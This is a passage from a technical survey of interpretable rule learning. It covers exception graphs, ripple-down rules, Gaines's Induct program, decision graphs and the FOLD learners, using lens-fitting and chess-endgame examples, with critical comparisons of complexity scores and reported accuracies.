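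Gaines also describes an optional mode in which KRS assumes that none of the unknown premises will turn out to be true. If this produces a contradiction, the program looks for the largest sets of premises it can assume false together, and may find several or none. Whether the assumption is sensible depends on the default. If the optician knows nothing about a patient, the assumption leads to "no lenses", which does no harm while she waits for the tests. With the chess graph, the program would call a position safe before anyone had looked at the board.

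## Turning rules and decision trees into an exception graph

An existing set of rules or an existing decision tree can become an exception graph without anyone going back to the expert. Gaines worked out the conversion and applied it to the lens problem and to a chess endgame. It has five steps:

1. If the starting point is a tree, turn each leaf into a rule by joining the conditions on its path, and drop any condition that makes no difference.
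2. Choose a default conclusion and delete every rule that leads to it.
3. Put the default in a node at the top and attach the remaining rules below it as exceptions.
4. Where several rules share a condition, move it into a node of its own above them. This is factoring. Repeat it within each group of rules.
5. Where several branches end in the same conclusion or have the same exceptions, keep one copy and draw an arrow to it from each branch.

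The second and third steps come from C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, which uses them to shorten its own rule sets. Induct carries out the last two steps and can apply them to rules from any source.

Deleting rules is safe only if the rules never conflict. The optician wrote her tenth rule, "if the patient is presbyopic, fit no lenses", to override rule 1 for one patient. Its conclusion is the default, so the second step would delete the rule, and the patient would get hard lenses again. To keep the correction, she would have to attach it as an exception to "hard lenses".

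The deletion also discards information. Rule 9 refuses lenses to presbyopic, long-sighted patients with astigmatism, and without it a reader can learn this only by noticing that no exception covers them. In a field without a complete table of cases, a patient the experts decided to turn away would look the same as one they never considered.

### The lens rules, step by step

Cendrowska's nine rules start as an exception graph with nine separate nodes and no arrows. Making "no lenses" the default removes rules 6 to 9. The other five are then directly below the default, each with three conditions of its own.

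All five require normal tear production, so that condition moves into a node just below the default. Rules 1 and 2 also require astigmatism, while rules 3 to 5 require its absence, which gives two more nodes. Rules 4 and 5 then differ only in the patient's age and fit into a single node, "young or pre-presbyopic". Finally, the branches that recommend the same lenses meet:

- No lenses (the default)
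  - Tear production normal
    - Not astigmatic
      - Long-sighted: soft lenses
      - Young or pre-presbyopic: soft lenses
    - Astigmatic
      - Short-sighted: hard lenses
      - Young: hard lenses

"Soft lenses" and "hard lenses" must each appear twice in the list, but the graph has one node for each, with two arrows entering it, so it has ten nodes in total.

The ID3 tree leads to the same graph. Four of its nine leaves recommend no lenses, and the conversion deletes them. Two of the five remaining paths contain a condition that makes no difference. One recommends soft lenses for presbyopic, long-sighted patients without astigmatism, but long-sighted patients without astigmatism get soft lenses at any age. The other recommends hard lenses for young, long-sighted patients with astigmatism, who would also get them if they were short-sighted. Without those two conditions, the five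 paths are rules 1 to 5.

Gaines also factored the nine rules without choosing a default. The resulting graph has thirteen nodes in two unconnected parts. One part is the graph above without its top node. In the other, three nodes lead to "no lenses": one for reduced tear production, one for presbyopic, short-sighted patients without astigmatism, and one for long-sighted patients with astigmatism who are presbyopic or pre-presbyopic.

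### Why there is more than one answer

Induct factors rules greedily, reporting the first factorisation it finds without searching for the smallest. Suppose three rules have the premises "A and B", "B and C" and "C and A". A program can factor out A, B or C, but each choice covers only two of the rules and leaves the third on its own.

In that example the three results are equally large, but a poor early choice can make the graph larger than necessary. After moving "tear production normal" to the top of the lens rules, a program might pull out "young" next because rules 2 and 4 are both about young patients. It would then have to test for astigmatism separately among the young patients and among everyone else. The graph would still be correct for all 24 patients, but it would have eleven nodes, and each answer about astigmatism would appear in two of them.

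Factoring also can't remove all repetition. In the ten-node graph, "young" appears once on the path to soft lenses and once on the path to hard ones, and a single node with arrows to both would mix up the two paths. Gaines conceded that his graphs might be "too flat" because they had no way to factor out knowledge repeated in different places.

Induct's own eight-node lens graph, described earlier, is another alternative, and in it the recommendation of soft lenses has its own exception. Induct produced a different graph when Gaines gave it two copies of the table and left the two patients who are exceptions to the hard-lens recommendation out of the second copy. That graph has seven nodes and treats astigmatism in the same way. It recommends hard lenses for every astigmatic patient with normal tear production. Long-sighted patients are an exception and get no lenses, but young long-sighted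 patients are an exception to that and get hard lenses. Gaines could imagine experts arguing over which version was best.

He did not regard this as a defect, because an expert may prefer a larger graph made of familiar concepts to a smaller one made of unfamiliar ones. He therefore wanted a program that offered alternatives. His drawing tool, KMap, let an expert rearrange a graph and paste it back into Induct, which counted the graph's errors on the stored cases.

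Recent work on decision trees has instead looked for a single standard form. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) describes a method that rewrites a tree as a simplified list of alternatives, each a set of conditions joined by "and". Trees that always give the same answers become the same list. McTavish, Seltzer and Donnelly (2026), in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, apply the idea to large collections of trees, keeping one tree, in its sparsest form, for each distinct way of dividing up the cases. A standard form is useful for comparing or counting structures, but a list of alternatives is harder to read because it repeats every shared condition, which factoring was meant to prevent.

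### A measure of complexity

To compare these structures, Gaines gave each a score:

complexity = (nodes + 2 × excess arcs + 2 × clauses) / 5

A clause is one test of an attribute or one conclusion. A condition that allows two values, such as "young or pre-presbyopic", counts as two clauses. Arcs are arrows. If a node has several arrows leaving it, all but the first are excess, and they stand in for the visual confusion of branching and crossing lines. Final nodes are those with no arrows leaving them, so the number of nodes that need a first arrow is nodes − final nodes. Subtracting this from the total number of arcs gives:

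excess arcs = arcs + final nodes − nodes

The ten-node lens graph has 11 arcs and 2 final nodes, so it has 11 + 2 − 10 = 3 excess arcs. Nine of its nodes hold one clause and the tenth holds two, making 11 clauses. Its score is (10 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 11) / 5 = 38/5 = 7.6.

The division by 5 makes the score of a binary decision tree equal to its number of nodes, a common measure of a tree's size. To see why, take a tree that asks *k* yes-or-no questions. In an exception graph the answers are nodes and the questions are not, so the tree has:

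- 2*k* nodes, two for each question;
- *k* + 1 final nodes, because the first question creates two branches and each later one splits one branch into two;
- 2*k* − 2 arcs, because one arrow enters every node except the two answers to the first question;
- (2*k* − 2) + (*k* + 1) − 2*k* = *k* − 1 excess arcs;
- 2*k* + (*k* + 1) = 3*k* + 1 clauses, one test for each node and one conclusion for each final node.

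The score is therefore (2*k* + 2(*k* − 1) + 2(3*k* + 1)) / 5 = 10*k*/5 = 2*k*, which is the number of nodes. Each question with three answers raises the score by a further 0.4 above the number of nodes. The lens tree has 14 nodes and asks about age, which has three values, in two places, so it scores 14 + 2 × 0.4 = 14.8.

For production rules without a default, the formula reduces to 0.6 for each rule and 0.4 for each condition. The nine lens rules have 25 conditions, so their score is 5.4 + 10 = 15.4.

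### What each step saves on the lens problem

Gaines did not score the version that places the five rules under a default without factoring them. Its score of 11.2 comes from applying his formula. The other values in the table are his.

| Lens structure | Nodes | Excess arcs | Clauses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine rules | 9 | 0 | 34 | 15.4 |
| ID3 tree | 14 | 7 | 23 | 14.8 |
| Rules factored, no default | 13 | 3 | 19 | 11.4 |
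| Rules with a default, not factored | 6 | 4 | 21 | 11.2 |
| Rules with a default, factored | 10 | 3 | 11 | 7.6 |
| Induct's second graph | 7 | 1 | 13 | 7.0 |
| Induct's first graph | 8 | 2 | 11 | 6.8 |

The default and the factoring contribute about equally. Adding the default first saves 4.2 points, and factoring then saves another 3.6. In the opposite order, factoring saves 4.0 and the default 3.8. Exceptions to exceptions, which only Induct's graphs have, save at most another 0.8.

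The choice of default matters too. If the optician made soft lenses the default, she could delete only three rules, and the unfactored score would be 12.6. Her program would also recommend soft lenses to anyone it had no rule for. The factoring that pulled out "young" too early scores 8.6, one point worse than the ten-node graph.

### The rook and the knight

Gaines considered the lens problem too simple to show whether the savings mattered, so he turned to one of Quinlan's chess problems, the rook-against-knight endgame used as an example earlier. Seven attributes describe each position. Three are true or false: whether the black king, the rook and the knight are in line, whether the rook bears on the black king, and whether it bears on the knight. The other four are distances of 1, 2 or 3 between pairs of pieces. The 647 cases cover all but one of the 648 possible combinations. The side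 with the knight is safe in 613 cases and lost in 34.

Every structure in the next table is correct for all 647 cases. The score for the unfactored default again comes from applying the formula to the printed rules.

| Chess structure | Nodes | Excess arcs | Clauses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID3 tree | 30 | 18 | 50 | 33.2 |
| C4.5 rules | 15 | 0 | 70 | 31.0 |
| Rules with a default, not factored | 7 | 5 | 37 | 18.2 |
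| Rules with a default, factored | 7 | 3 | 10 | 6.6 |
| The same, with an empty node added | 8 | 2 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Induct's graph | 7 | 1 | 11 | 6.2 |

The entry for the C4.5 rules looks wrong, because the fifteen rules that Gaines prints contain 60 clauses, not 70. That would make their score 27.0. The exception graphs are still about a quarter as complex.

Of the initial 27.0 points, the default saves 8.8 and factoring saves 11.6. Factoring saves more here than in the lens problem because the six rules for "lost" repeat so much of one another. The default saves points by removing nine of the fifteen rules, but those nine were short. An empty node, which only gathers arrows so that they don't cross, saves 0.2.

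A sentence describing the thirty-node tree would fill most of a page, but Gaines put the factored graph into a much shorter one: the game is safe unless the black king, the rook and the knight are in line, the rook bears on both the king and the knight, the knight is either 3 from the black king or 1 from the white king, and the rook is either 2 or 3 from the black king or 1 from the white king.

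Induct's graph has the lowest score, but it is harder to say aloud. In this graph, discussed earlier, "lost" has an exception, "safe", which has an exception of its own. Of the 44 cases that reach the first "lost", 30 stop there, 10 turn out safe and 4 are lost after all. When Gaines himself put the graph into words, he wrote "won" at one point where the graph has "safe". The graph lowers the score by 0.4 points, but the formula does not measure the difficulty of keeping track of three reversals.

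Unnecessary conditions in the rules also make factoring less effective. Cendrowska's program PRISM found nearly the same fifteen chess rules, but two of them contained unnecessary conditions. These raised the score of the rules by only 4 per cent, from 31.0 to 32.2, but raised the score of the factored graph by 18 per cent, from 6.6 to 7.8, because rules that differ in an irrelevant condition are harder to factor together. Rules written by several people over several years would presumably contain more unnecessary conditions than PRISM's.

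### What the weights were chosen to do

Gaines chose the score's weights so that it would fall for each of four redrawings he already considered improvements: combining two consecutive nodes, factoring a shared condition, merging a shared conclusion, and adding an empty node to avoid crossed lines. In his four small examples, each redrawing lowers the score by exactly 0.2. A lower score is therefore not independent evidence that a graph is clearer.

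Factoring one condition out of two rules removes a clause and adds a node. This lowers the score because a clause counts twice as much as a node. If they counted equally, the score would stay the same.

Some of the comparisons depend on the choice of weights. Gaines used the lens scores, 14.8 for the tree and 15.4 for the rules, to argue that Cendrowska's case for rules over trees was not justified. Equal weights reverse the order, giving totals of 44 for the tree and 43 for the rules. Induct's two lens graphs, which scored 6.8 and 7.0, would also tie with equal weights.

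Conclusions based on the large differences are much more reliable. The chess graphs have 10 or 11 clauses, compared with 50 for the tree and 60 for the rules. They have 7 or 8 nodes, compared with 30 for the tree and 15 for the rules. The separate rules do better only on excess arcs, because they have no arrows. No sensible weighting of these measures would make the tree look simpler than the graphs.

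This shows that the graphs are smaller. Gaines thought the scores matched the differences in complexity he could see, and he found it easier to imagine a chess expert using the graphs than the tree or the rules. He called for psychological experiments to check the measure against people's understanding, and said other formulas might do better.

### Decision graphs

Other researchers were merging the repeated parts of trees at about the same time. Jon Oliver, at Monash University in Australia, added a "join" to the decision tree, so that two branches could lead to the same further tests. *Decision Graphs* gives the example of a conclusion that holds if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both true or if *x*₃ and *x*₄ are both true. A tree has to repeat the second pair of tests, as in Cendrowska's abstract case, but a decision graph needs only one copy, which both branches join.

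A decision graph is closer to a tree than an exception graph is. Each case still follows a single path, each node tests one attribute, and conclusions appear only at the ends. It has no defaults or exceptions.

For the chess problem, the ID3 tree contains 11 tests and 20 leaves, and it repeats the tests on the rook's distances under several branches. Rejoining those branches produces a decision graph with only seven tests and two outcomes. Gaines's formula gives this graph a score of about 14, compared with 33.2 for the tree. Rejoining therefore accounts for more than two-thirds of the reduction from the tree to the exception graphs, without using any exceptions. Most of the rest comes from the default, which makes it unnecessary to draw the branches that end in "safe".

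By contrast, the ID3 tree for the lens problem has no two identical groups of tests, so joining branches would merge its nine leaves into three but leave all six tests in place.

In *Bottom-Up Induction of Oblivious Read-Once Decision Graphs*, Kohavi studied a stricter version in which every path tests the attributes in the same order. For any given order there is exactly one graph with no redundant nodes, a uniqueness that exception graphs lack. But the order can greatly affect the graph's size. Oliver's example can be extended to ten pairs of attributes, where the conclusion holds if both members of any pair are true. A graph that tests each pair together needs about twenty tests. A graph that tests the first member of every pair before any of the second members must distinguish about a thousand combinations of earlier answers. An exception graph needs only twelve nodes (a default, one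 node for each pair and a shared conclusion) because it can put both members of a pair in one premise, and the premises need no order.

Kohavi's program did best on artificial problems that suit such graphs. In one, it had to decide whether an odd number of five yes-or-no attributes were true, with five irrelevant attributes mixed in. The program was right every time, while ID3 was right 55.2 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. On the voting records of members of the US Congress, the only natural data in his comparison, the program and ID3 both scored 94.1 per cent, and C4.5 in its standard setting scored 97.0 per cent.

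Decision graphs remained much rarer than trees. *Optimal Decision Diagrams for Classification* (Florio, Martins and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the difficulty of learning graphs. Oliver's method was greedy, choosing at each step whether to split a branch or join two. *Using the Minimum Description Length Principle to Infer Reduced Ordered Decision Graphs* reports that a similar approach failed on harder problems because it joined branches too early. Most other methods first grew a tree and then merged parts of it, so they often inherited the order of the tree's tests. Florio and colleagues used an optimisation program to choose the tests and connections together. Their graphs were more accurate than optimal trees and took about as much computing to find.

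Like the tree-first methods, Gaines's conversion can rearrange the conditions in its input, but it can't find different ones that would make the graph simpler.

Merging also does not always make a structure smaller. In *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) converted decision trees for controlling machines and software into merged diagrams with a fixed order of tests. The diagrams matched or beat the trees for size in half of the cases. In the others, the fixed order added more to the size than merging removed. Chakraborty and colleagues expect merged diagrams to be easier to follow for the same reason that programmers avoid duplicated code. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) likewise treats merging as an aid to interpretation because it avoids repeated branches. Both papers infer clarity from the structure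 of the diagram, as Gaines did with his score.

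## Learning rules with exceptions from data

Gaines's conversion needs existing rules or an existing tree. His program Induct can also learn rules with exceptions directly from a table of cases, which is how he got his smallest lens and chess graphs. Induct extends PRISM, the program that produced Cendrowska's nine lens rules, with a statistical test that helps it handle errors in the data.

### How Induct builds a rule

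Gaines and Compton describe a procedure that builds one rule at a time:

1. Pick the most common conclusion among the cases, apart from any conclusion that is already the default.
2. Start with an empty premise, which covers every case.
3. Try every possible attribute value as an extra condition, and pick the one whose result would be hardest to match by luck.
4. Work out the probability that the improvement is luck. If it is below a chosen threshold, keep the condition and go back to step 3. Otherwise, stop.

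Steps 3 and 4 use the same formula. Suppose there are *e* cases, of which *q* have the conclusion that Induct is looking for. A premise covers *s* cases and is right about *c* of them. A case picked at random has the right conclusion with probability p = q/e, so the probability that *s* random picks would include at least *c* right ones is

r = Σ C(s, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ˢ⁻ⁱ, where i runs from c to s

C(s, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *s*. If the premise is correct for every case it covers, the formula reduces to r = pˢ.

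In the lens data, once "no lenses" is the default, the next most common conclusion is soft lenses, which 5 of the 24 patients need. To test whether an extra condition is a real improvement, the natural approach is to apply the formula only to the patients the rule already covers:

| Condition added | Patients before (needing soft) | Patients after (needing soft) | Probability of doing as well by luck |
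|---|---|---|---|
| not astigmatic | 24 (5) | 12 (5) | 0.084 |
| tear production normal | 12 (5) | 6 (5) | 0.049 |
| long-sighted | 6 (5) | 3 (3) | 0.58 |

The third condition would make the rule perfect, but picking three of those six patients at random would do as well more than half the time. Induct therefore stops after two conditions, with a rule that is wrong about one patient.

It then runs the whole procedure again on two groups. Among the six patients the rule covers, it looks for exceptions, which go on the rule's if-true link. Among the other 18, it looks for further rules, which go on the if-false link. Each new rule leads to two more searches, until nothing is left to correct. The result is a ripple-down tree:

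- Rule 0 (always true): fit no lenses.
  - *If true*, rule 1: if the patient is not astigmatic and tear production is normal, fit soft lenses.
    - *If true*, rule 2: if the patient is presbyopic and short-sighted, fit no lenses.
    - *If false*, rule 3: if the patient is short-sighted and tear production is normal, fit hard lenses.
      - *If false*, rule 4: if the patient is young and tear production is normal, fit hard lenses.

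These five rules have eight conditions between them, while Cendrowska's nine have 25.

### What the threshold changes

A strict threshold makes Induct stop early, so it produces general rules with many exceptions, while a looser one produces more specific rules with fewer exceptions. With a threshold of 0.6, for instance, Induct would have added "long-sighted" to rule 1 and needed no exception there, but it would have needed another rule for the remaining short-sighted patients. Either structure can be completely accurate. Gaines and Compton compare the choice to the cognitive style in which a human expert might present the same knowledge.

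The threshold affects accuracy when exceptions are rare. Rule 2 is based on one patient out of six, so its *r* is 1/6, or about 0.17. With a threshold of 0.05, Induct would treat her case as an error in the data and recommend soft lenses.

Ignoring rare cases is sensible when the data contains errors. Quinlan had published a test with nine relevant yes-or-no attributes, one irrelevant attribute and errors in 10 per cent of the data. ID3 produced a tree of 187 nodes. With a threshold of 1 per cent, Induct found four rules that exactly matched the pattern Quinlan had used to generate the data. Its error rate on new cases was 10 per cent, the lowest possible.

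For the thyroid data, Gaines and Compton tried thresholds from 5 to 100 per cent and found the best balance between errors and size at 37.5 per cent. The right threshold evidently depends on the data, so someone has to find it for each data set.

In Induct, a case with a missing value can count against a rule but never in its favour. An expert can therefore enter rules as cases, leaving blank the attributes each rule doesn't mention. Induct then returns the same rules or an equivalent smaller set.

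### Hand-built and learned thyroid rules

The Garvan thyroid data allowed a comparison between Induct and a human expert. Mansuri, Kim, Compton and Sammut had divided 9,514 cases into 8,000 for building rules and 1,514 for testing them. Gaines and Compton added Induct to their results:

| Method | Rules | Errors on test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ripple-down rules written by an expert | 550 | 2.8% |
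| ID3 | 502 | 2.71% |
| Induct | 195 | 2.31% |

The three were about equally accurate. The percentages correspond to roughly 42, 41 and 35 mistakes, and chance could easily account for a difference of seven. Induct needed far fewer rules, but its rules are longer, so the count overstates its advantage.

The expert is still needed, because a new laboratory would not have the 8,000 cases that the program had. He also came surprisingly close to the program, given that he worked from one wrong conclusion at a time.

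Experts writing rules for PEIRS also invented attributes that were not in the data. Some were ranges of an existing measurement, which a program could have found with enough cases, but others were entirely new.

Learning programs usually also need someone to label the cases. Richards describes a study in which Pham and Hoffmann wrote ripple-down rules to classify sentences in scientific papers. Their rules did far better than three standard learning methods, including C4.5, on the same sentences. Writing the rules took a small fraction of the time needed to label the sentences, because one rule could cover many of them. The expert's advantage may be greater with language than with thyroid tests, because the features that might matter in a sentence are harder to list in advance.

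Rules can come from both experts and data. For the Garvan cases, Induct took less than a second to propose a new rule, and an expert could then accept or change it. Richards also reports experiments by Yoshida and Motoda with a system that could switch between an expert and data as its source of rules. The system beat C4.5 except when it used data alone. When the mix of cases changed over time, deleting old knowledge helped, though standard ripple-down rules never do this.

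### A chess endgame with and without the experts' plan

Experts can also help a learning program by dividing a problem into parts. Alen Shapiro did this with a chess endgame in which White has a king and a pawn one step from becoming a queen, and Black has a king and a rook. White wins in 129,825 of the 209,718 legal positions. Shapiro asked chess experts to break the question of whether White wins into nine subproblems, each with no more than seven attributes. Each attribute had to be simple enough to compute with less than a screenful of code.

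One subproblem is to decide the outcome of the game, and the other eight are intermediate questions, such as whether Black has a good delayed skewer. A skewer is an attack on a valuable piece that has to move, exposing another piece behind it. ID3 learned a tree for each subproblem, and the nine trees had 122 nodes in total. The experts had defined 36 attributes, which reduced the legal positions to 3,196 combinations of values, or attribute vectors.

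Gaines first kept the nine subproblems and replaced ID3 with Induct, which produced nine small exception graphs. According to the top one, White wins unless the black rook is safe from capture and at least one of these is true:

- there is a simple delay to queening the pawn;
- a black piece controls the square where the pawn would become a queen;
- the white king is in stalemate;
- Black has a good delayed skewer.

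The graph for the delayed skewer is also short. The threat exists if the pieces form a special pattern called an opposition, or if five other conditions all hold.

Gaines then merged the nine graphs into one, replacing each intermediate answer with the conditions that produced it. This was mostly straightforward, but he had to add conditions where one graph used the opposite of another's answer, and where a subproblem had exceptions to its exceptions.

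Finally, he gave Induct the 3,196 vectors without telling it about the subproblems. The graph it learned was about as simple as the merged one and had largely the same upper part. There were some differences:

- **Stalemate:** Induct did not use this attribute, although it accounts for 47 cases in the merged graph. Other paths already covered 45 of them, and a different rule covered the remaining two.
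- **The rook:** Induct left out the test of whether the rook was safe on some paths, where it makes no difference.
- **The delayed skewer:** Induct considered this threat only when the white king was not in check. Gaines thought the experts had probably intended this too.

The graphs differ more on 53 rare cases, under 2 per cent of the total, which are exceptions to the upper part. Induct reproduced one of the experts' exceptions exactly, but its exceptions about checks and about the white king on the pawn's promotion square only loosely resemble theirs. Gaines suggests that there were too few cases to identify the relevant attributes. He also doubts that the experts' version is a reliable standard for these cases, because Shapiro's limits had forced them to simplify the situations somewhat artificially. He left it to chess experts to judge which version makes more sense.

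The 53 cases could matter more in play than one would expect from their number, because a vector represents about 66 positions on average. Gaines does not report how many these 53 represent.

An earlier attempt shows that a correct solution to this problem can be large. With human guidance, Stephen Muggleton's program Duce divided the problem into 13 subproblems with 553 rules. Gaines considered this solution at least ten times the size of either of his graphs.

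Induct could work without the experts' plan, but it still depended on their attributes. Gaines concluded that most of the experts' knowledge was in the attributes, since an expert's choice of attributes already shows which subproblem is being considered. People had already taken the large step from the positions of the pieces to concepts such as "good delayed skewer". He compared Induct to a player who already knows what a skewer is and has read books on the endgame, not to a beginner.

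### Guarantees about learned exceptions

These experiments don't show how many cases a program needs before anyone should trust its rules. Kivinen, Mannila and Ukkonen (1992), in *Learning Hierarchical Rule Sets*, studied this question for rules arranged in up to *k* levels, where a rule on a higher level overrides any rule below it. They proved that a program can learn such rules in the sense known as PAC, or "probably approximately correct". Rivest explains that in PAC learning, the program receives examples drawn at random from a fixed but unknown source, and has to find a good answer with relatively few examples and relatively little computing time.

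Finding the shortest correct set of rules is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large problem. Kivinen, Mannila and colleagues, in *An Algorithm for Learning Hierarchical Classifiers*, therefore settle for a reasonably short one:

1. Choose a default. Every case with a different conclusion is an exception.
2. Give each possible rule a cost based on the length of its conditions. If the rule makes mistakes, add the cost of the further exceptions needed to correct them.
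3. Keep adding the rule that covers the remaining exceptions at the lowest cost per case, until none are left.

Choosing rules greedily in this way gives a total size at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N times the minimum, where N is the number of exceptions to cover. For 100 exceptions, this is about 5.2 times. The excess can build up over several levels. If the smallest correct set has size *n* and *k* levels, and the program is given *m* examples, the size of its answer is at most proportional to (log m)ᵏnᵏ. For two levels, a smallest set of size 10 and 1,000 examples, that expression is about 4,800, more than the number of examples. The result guarantees that the problem stays feasible as it grows, but not that the rules will be short enough to read.

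In practice, the rules can be much shorter than the bound. Kivinen and colleagues used the program to learn where to hyphenate Finnish words. In their example, "hyphenation", the rule might allow breaks only before "ph", between "n" and "a", and between "a" and "t". From 1,706 Finnish words, the program learned a two-level set of 100 patterns, averaging four characters each, that was right about all 14,880 possible breaks. An earlier method produced a network of about 100 states and 250 transitions, which was too large to understand easily. About 98 per cent of the breaks the network proposed were correct, though it missed some. Kivinen and colleagues give no comparable figure for their rules on new words.

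Their exceptions also differ from those in a ripple-down tree. A rule on a higher level applies everywhere, so it must be correct for every case it matches or have exceptions of its own. Induct's lens rule 3 would not meet this requirement, because it relies on rule 1 to handle the patients without astigmatism first.

Richards credits Tobias Scheffer with giving the ripple-down version an algebraic foundation in 1996. Scheffer's program, Cut95, handles numerical measurements by learning ranges of values. It generalises from individual examples, then uses exceptions to narrow rules that have become too broad. Pham and Sammut used it to help soccer-playing robot dogs recognise objects, and it did about as well as hand-written rules.

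The assumption of a fixed source limits the PAC guarantee. It would not have protected the thyroid laboratory, whose cases changed over the decade.

### The FOLD programs

A newer family of programs learns exceptions in the form of logic programs. *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* introduced the original program, FOLD, in 2017. Written in its notation, the lens rule for soft lenses would be:

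```
soft(X) :- tears(X, normal), astigmatic(X, no), not ab1(X).
ab1(X)  :- age(X, presbyopic), prescription(X, short_sighted).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and "ab" stands for "abnormal". Patient X should have soft lenses if her tear production is normal and she is not astigmatic, unless the program can show that she is abnormal in the way the second line defines.

To learn such a rule, FOLD first adds conditions that cover the right cases and avoid the wrong ones. Any wrong cases it still covers must be exceptions or errors in the data. FOLD then swaps the two groups and runs again, now trying to cover the wrong cases and avoid the right ones. If it finds a pattern, it makes the pattern a named exception. If it finds none, it can list the individual cases instead. A named exception can have exceptions of its own, which FOLD finds by swapping the groups again. *Heuristic Based Induction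 of Answer Set Programs* (2018) uses the example of a bird, which flies unless it is abnormal.

Huaduo Wang and Gopal Gupta's *FOLD-R++* (2021) made the method faster and allowed conditions such as "not astigmatic" in the main part of a rule. It decides when to stop adding conditions more simply than Induct does. The user sets a maximum ratio of exceptions to cases that follow the default, as *FOLD-TR* (2022) explains. With a ratio of 0.5, the program would stop at the two conditions in the lens rule, which leave one exception and five patients who need soft lenses.

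Unlike Induct's test, the ratio does not depend on the amount of data. If the table had 100 copies of every patient, the ratio would be the same, but luck could no longer explain the improvement from adding "long-sighted". Induct would then add the condition, making the rule more specific.

### Recent results for FOLD-R++ and FOLD-SE

In *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*, Wielinga and Heyninck (2025) mainly wanted rules that could correct another program's uncertain answers. They also tested FOLD-R++ alone on five medical and biological data sets. The table compares its accuracy with that of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and is much harder to read. Each figure is an average over ten random divisions of the data.

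| Data set | FOLD-R++ | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 74.3% | 79.4% |
| Autism screening | 93.4% | 97.4% |
| Breast cancer | 94.4% | 96.4% |
| *E. coli* proteins | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Kidney disease | 62.0% | 100.0% |

On the first four data sets, readable rules scored between one and five percentage points lower. The kidney result looks like a fault in the experiment. About 62 per cent of the patients in that data set have kidney disease, so a program could get the same score by diagnosing it in everyone. In a separate study, the same algorithm scored 97.5 per cent on kidney data. The problem may have arisen when Wielinga and Heyninck converted the rules and rescaled the numbers to run them in another program.

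The rules also changed from one division of the data to the next, and some were hard to follow. Under one rule, a patient has no heart disease if a scan result is normal and the maximum heart rate is above 71, unless any of seven named exceptions applies, and at least one of those has its own exception. Wielinga and Heyninck's explanation of a case shows how easily a reader can lose track. They report that a patient met both conditions and that the exception they discuss did not apply. That supports "no disease", but the program had changed its answer to "disease", so another exception must have applied, which they do not mention.

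FOLD-SE, a later program from the same laboratory as FOLD-R++, is designed to produce fewer rules. Murthy, Sebastian and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Comparative Analysis of FOLD-SE vs. FOLD-R++ in Binary Classification*. Across 11 data sets, FOLD-SE produced 56 rules, including exceptions, and FOLD-R++ produced 130. For loan applications, the numbers were 2 and 42. On the ten data sets with accuracy figures, average accuracy was almost the same, at 88.5 per cent for FOLD-SE and 88.2 per cent for FOLD-R++. But FOLD-SE was less accurate on six of the ten, and its average depends heavily on a 17-point lead on one data set. The study also ran each program only once per data set, so the reduction in rules is more convincing than the claim of equal accuracy.

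Murthy and colleagues also report that FOLD-SE beat XGBoost, a leading method that combines many trees, with perfect scores on five of seven data sets. XGBoost scored 72 per cent on one of these, which involves identifying types of glass. I would disregard this comparison. The researchers added a column of ID numbers when preparing the data for FOLD-SE, and they do not say whether the program could use it. The standard files for three of the data sets, including the glass one, list the cases grouped by type, so a row number would almost reveal the type. The two programs also ran with different settings and on different systems.

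### Correct answers from inconsistent rules

A reader will probably take "fit soft lenses, unless the patient is presbyopic and short-sighted" as a general truth with an exception. In *Toward Defeasible Machine Learning* (2026), Madzime and Meyer asked when learned rules justify that reading. They studied programs that answer yes or no by applying the most specific rule that matches a case, and found that these programs can give the right answers even when their rules make no sense as a set of defaults.

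Their example has three rules, which in the optician's terms might be:

1. If the patient is young, fit lenses.
2. If the patient is young and astigmatic, fit no lenses.
3. If the patient is young and not astigmatic, fit no lenses.

Every young patient matches rule 2 or rule 3, so the program never recommends lenses for them. If that advice is right, the program is completely accurate, and rule 1 does no harm because it never determines the advice. But read as defaults, the rules mean that young patients normally need lenses, and also that young patients of either possible kind normally don't.

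The contradiction also affects the other two rules. Rational closure, a standard method of reasoning with defaults, sorts rules into levels. It first treats every rule as if it had no exceptions and looks for premises that lead to a contradiction. Rules whose premises don't lead to a contradiction form the lowest level, and the others go on to another round. With a default, an exception and an exception to the exception, each round removes one rule. Here, all three premises lead to a contradiction in every round, so the method never assigns any rule to a level.

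The remedy is to delete any rule that more specific rules always override, and to repeat this until no such rule remains. The program's answers stay the same because the deleted rules never determined an answer. Deleting rule 1 leaves two rules that are consistent with each other.

Madzime and Meyer proved that the remaining rules form a sound set of defaults if, whenever two rules can match the same case and disagree, one contains all the other's conditions and at least one more. The program's answers then agree with three standard systems of default reasoning, including rational closure, although those systems do not always agree with one another.

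The rules in the optician's first ripple-down tree do not meet this condition if their order is ignored, because her rules for astigmatic patients and for presbyopic, short-sighted patients overlap. Adding "not astigmatic" to the later rule removes the overlap, as it does when converting the tree to an exception graph.

Madzime and Meyer take their own rules from an ordinary decision tree, one from each leaf and one from each earlier node whose most common conclusion differs from that of the node above it. These rules always meet the condition, because any two nodes are either on the same path, where the lower one has more conditions, or on separate branches, and no case can follow both.

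On breast-cancer data, this produced 13 rules that were 94.6 per cent accurate. RIPPER, a conventional rule learner, produced 6 rules that were 95.0 per cent accurate. It also used fewer rules on the other two data sets, about mushrooms and bank marketing. The rule sets with exceptions were therefore not especially short, and they could not be more accurate than the trees they came from, because they give the same answers. The exceptions do provide a justification for reading the rules as defaults and exceptions.

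The proof applies only when every attribute of a case is known. If a value is missing, the program still uses the most specific matching rule, but the three systems handle missing values differently and may give different answers.

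## Whether people understand exception structures better

A set of default rules can be sound and still be hard for a person to follow. Gaines called his exception graphs comprehensible, but his papers on them report no test of what readers understood. Whether he was right depends partly on what "comprehensible" means, because a structure can be easy to understand in one way and hard in another.

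### Four meanings of "comprehensible"

Suppose the optician gives a trainee the eight-node lens graph. Someone might call it comprehensible for any of four reasons:

- It is small, so the trainee can take it all in at once.
- It uses familiar concepts. She already thinks of patients as astigmatic or presbyopic.
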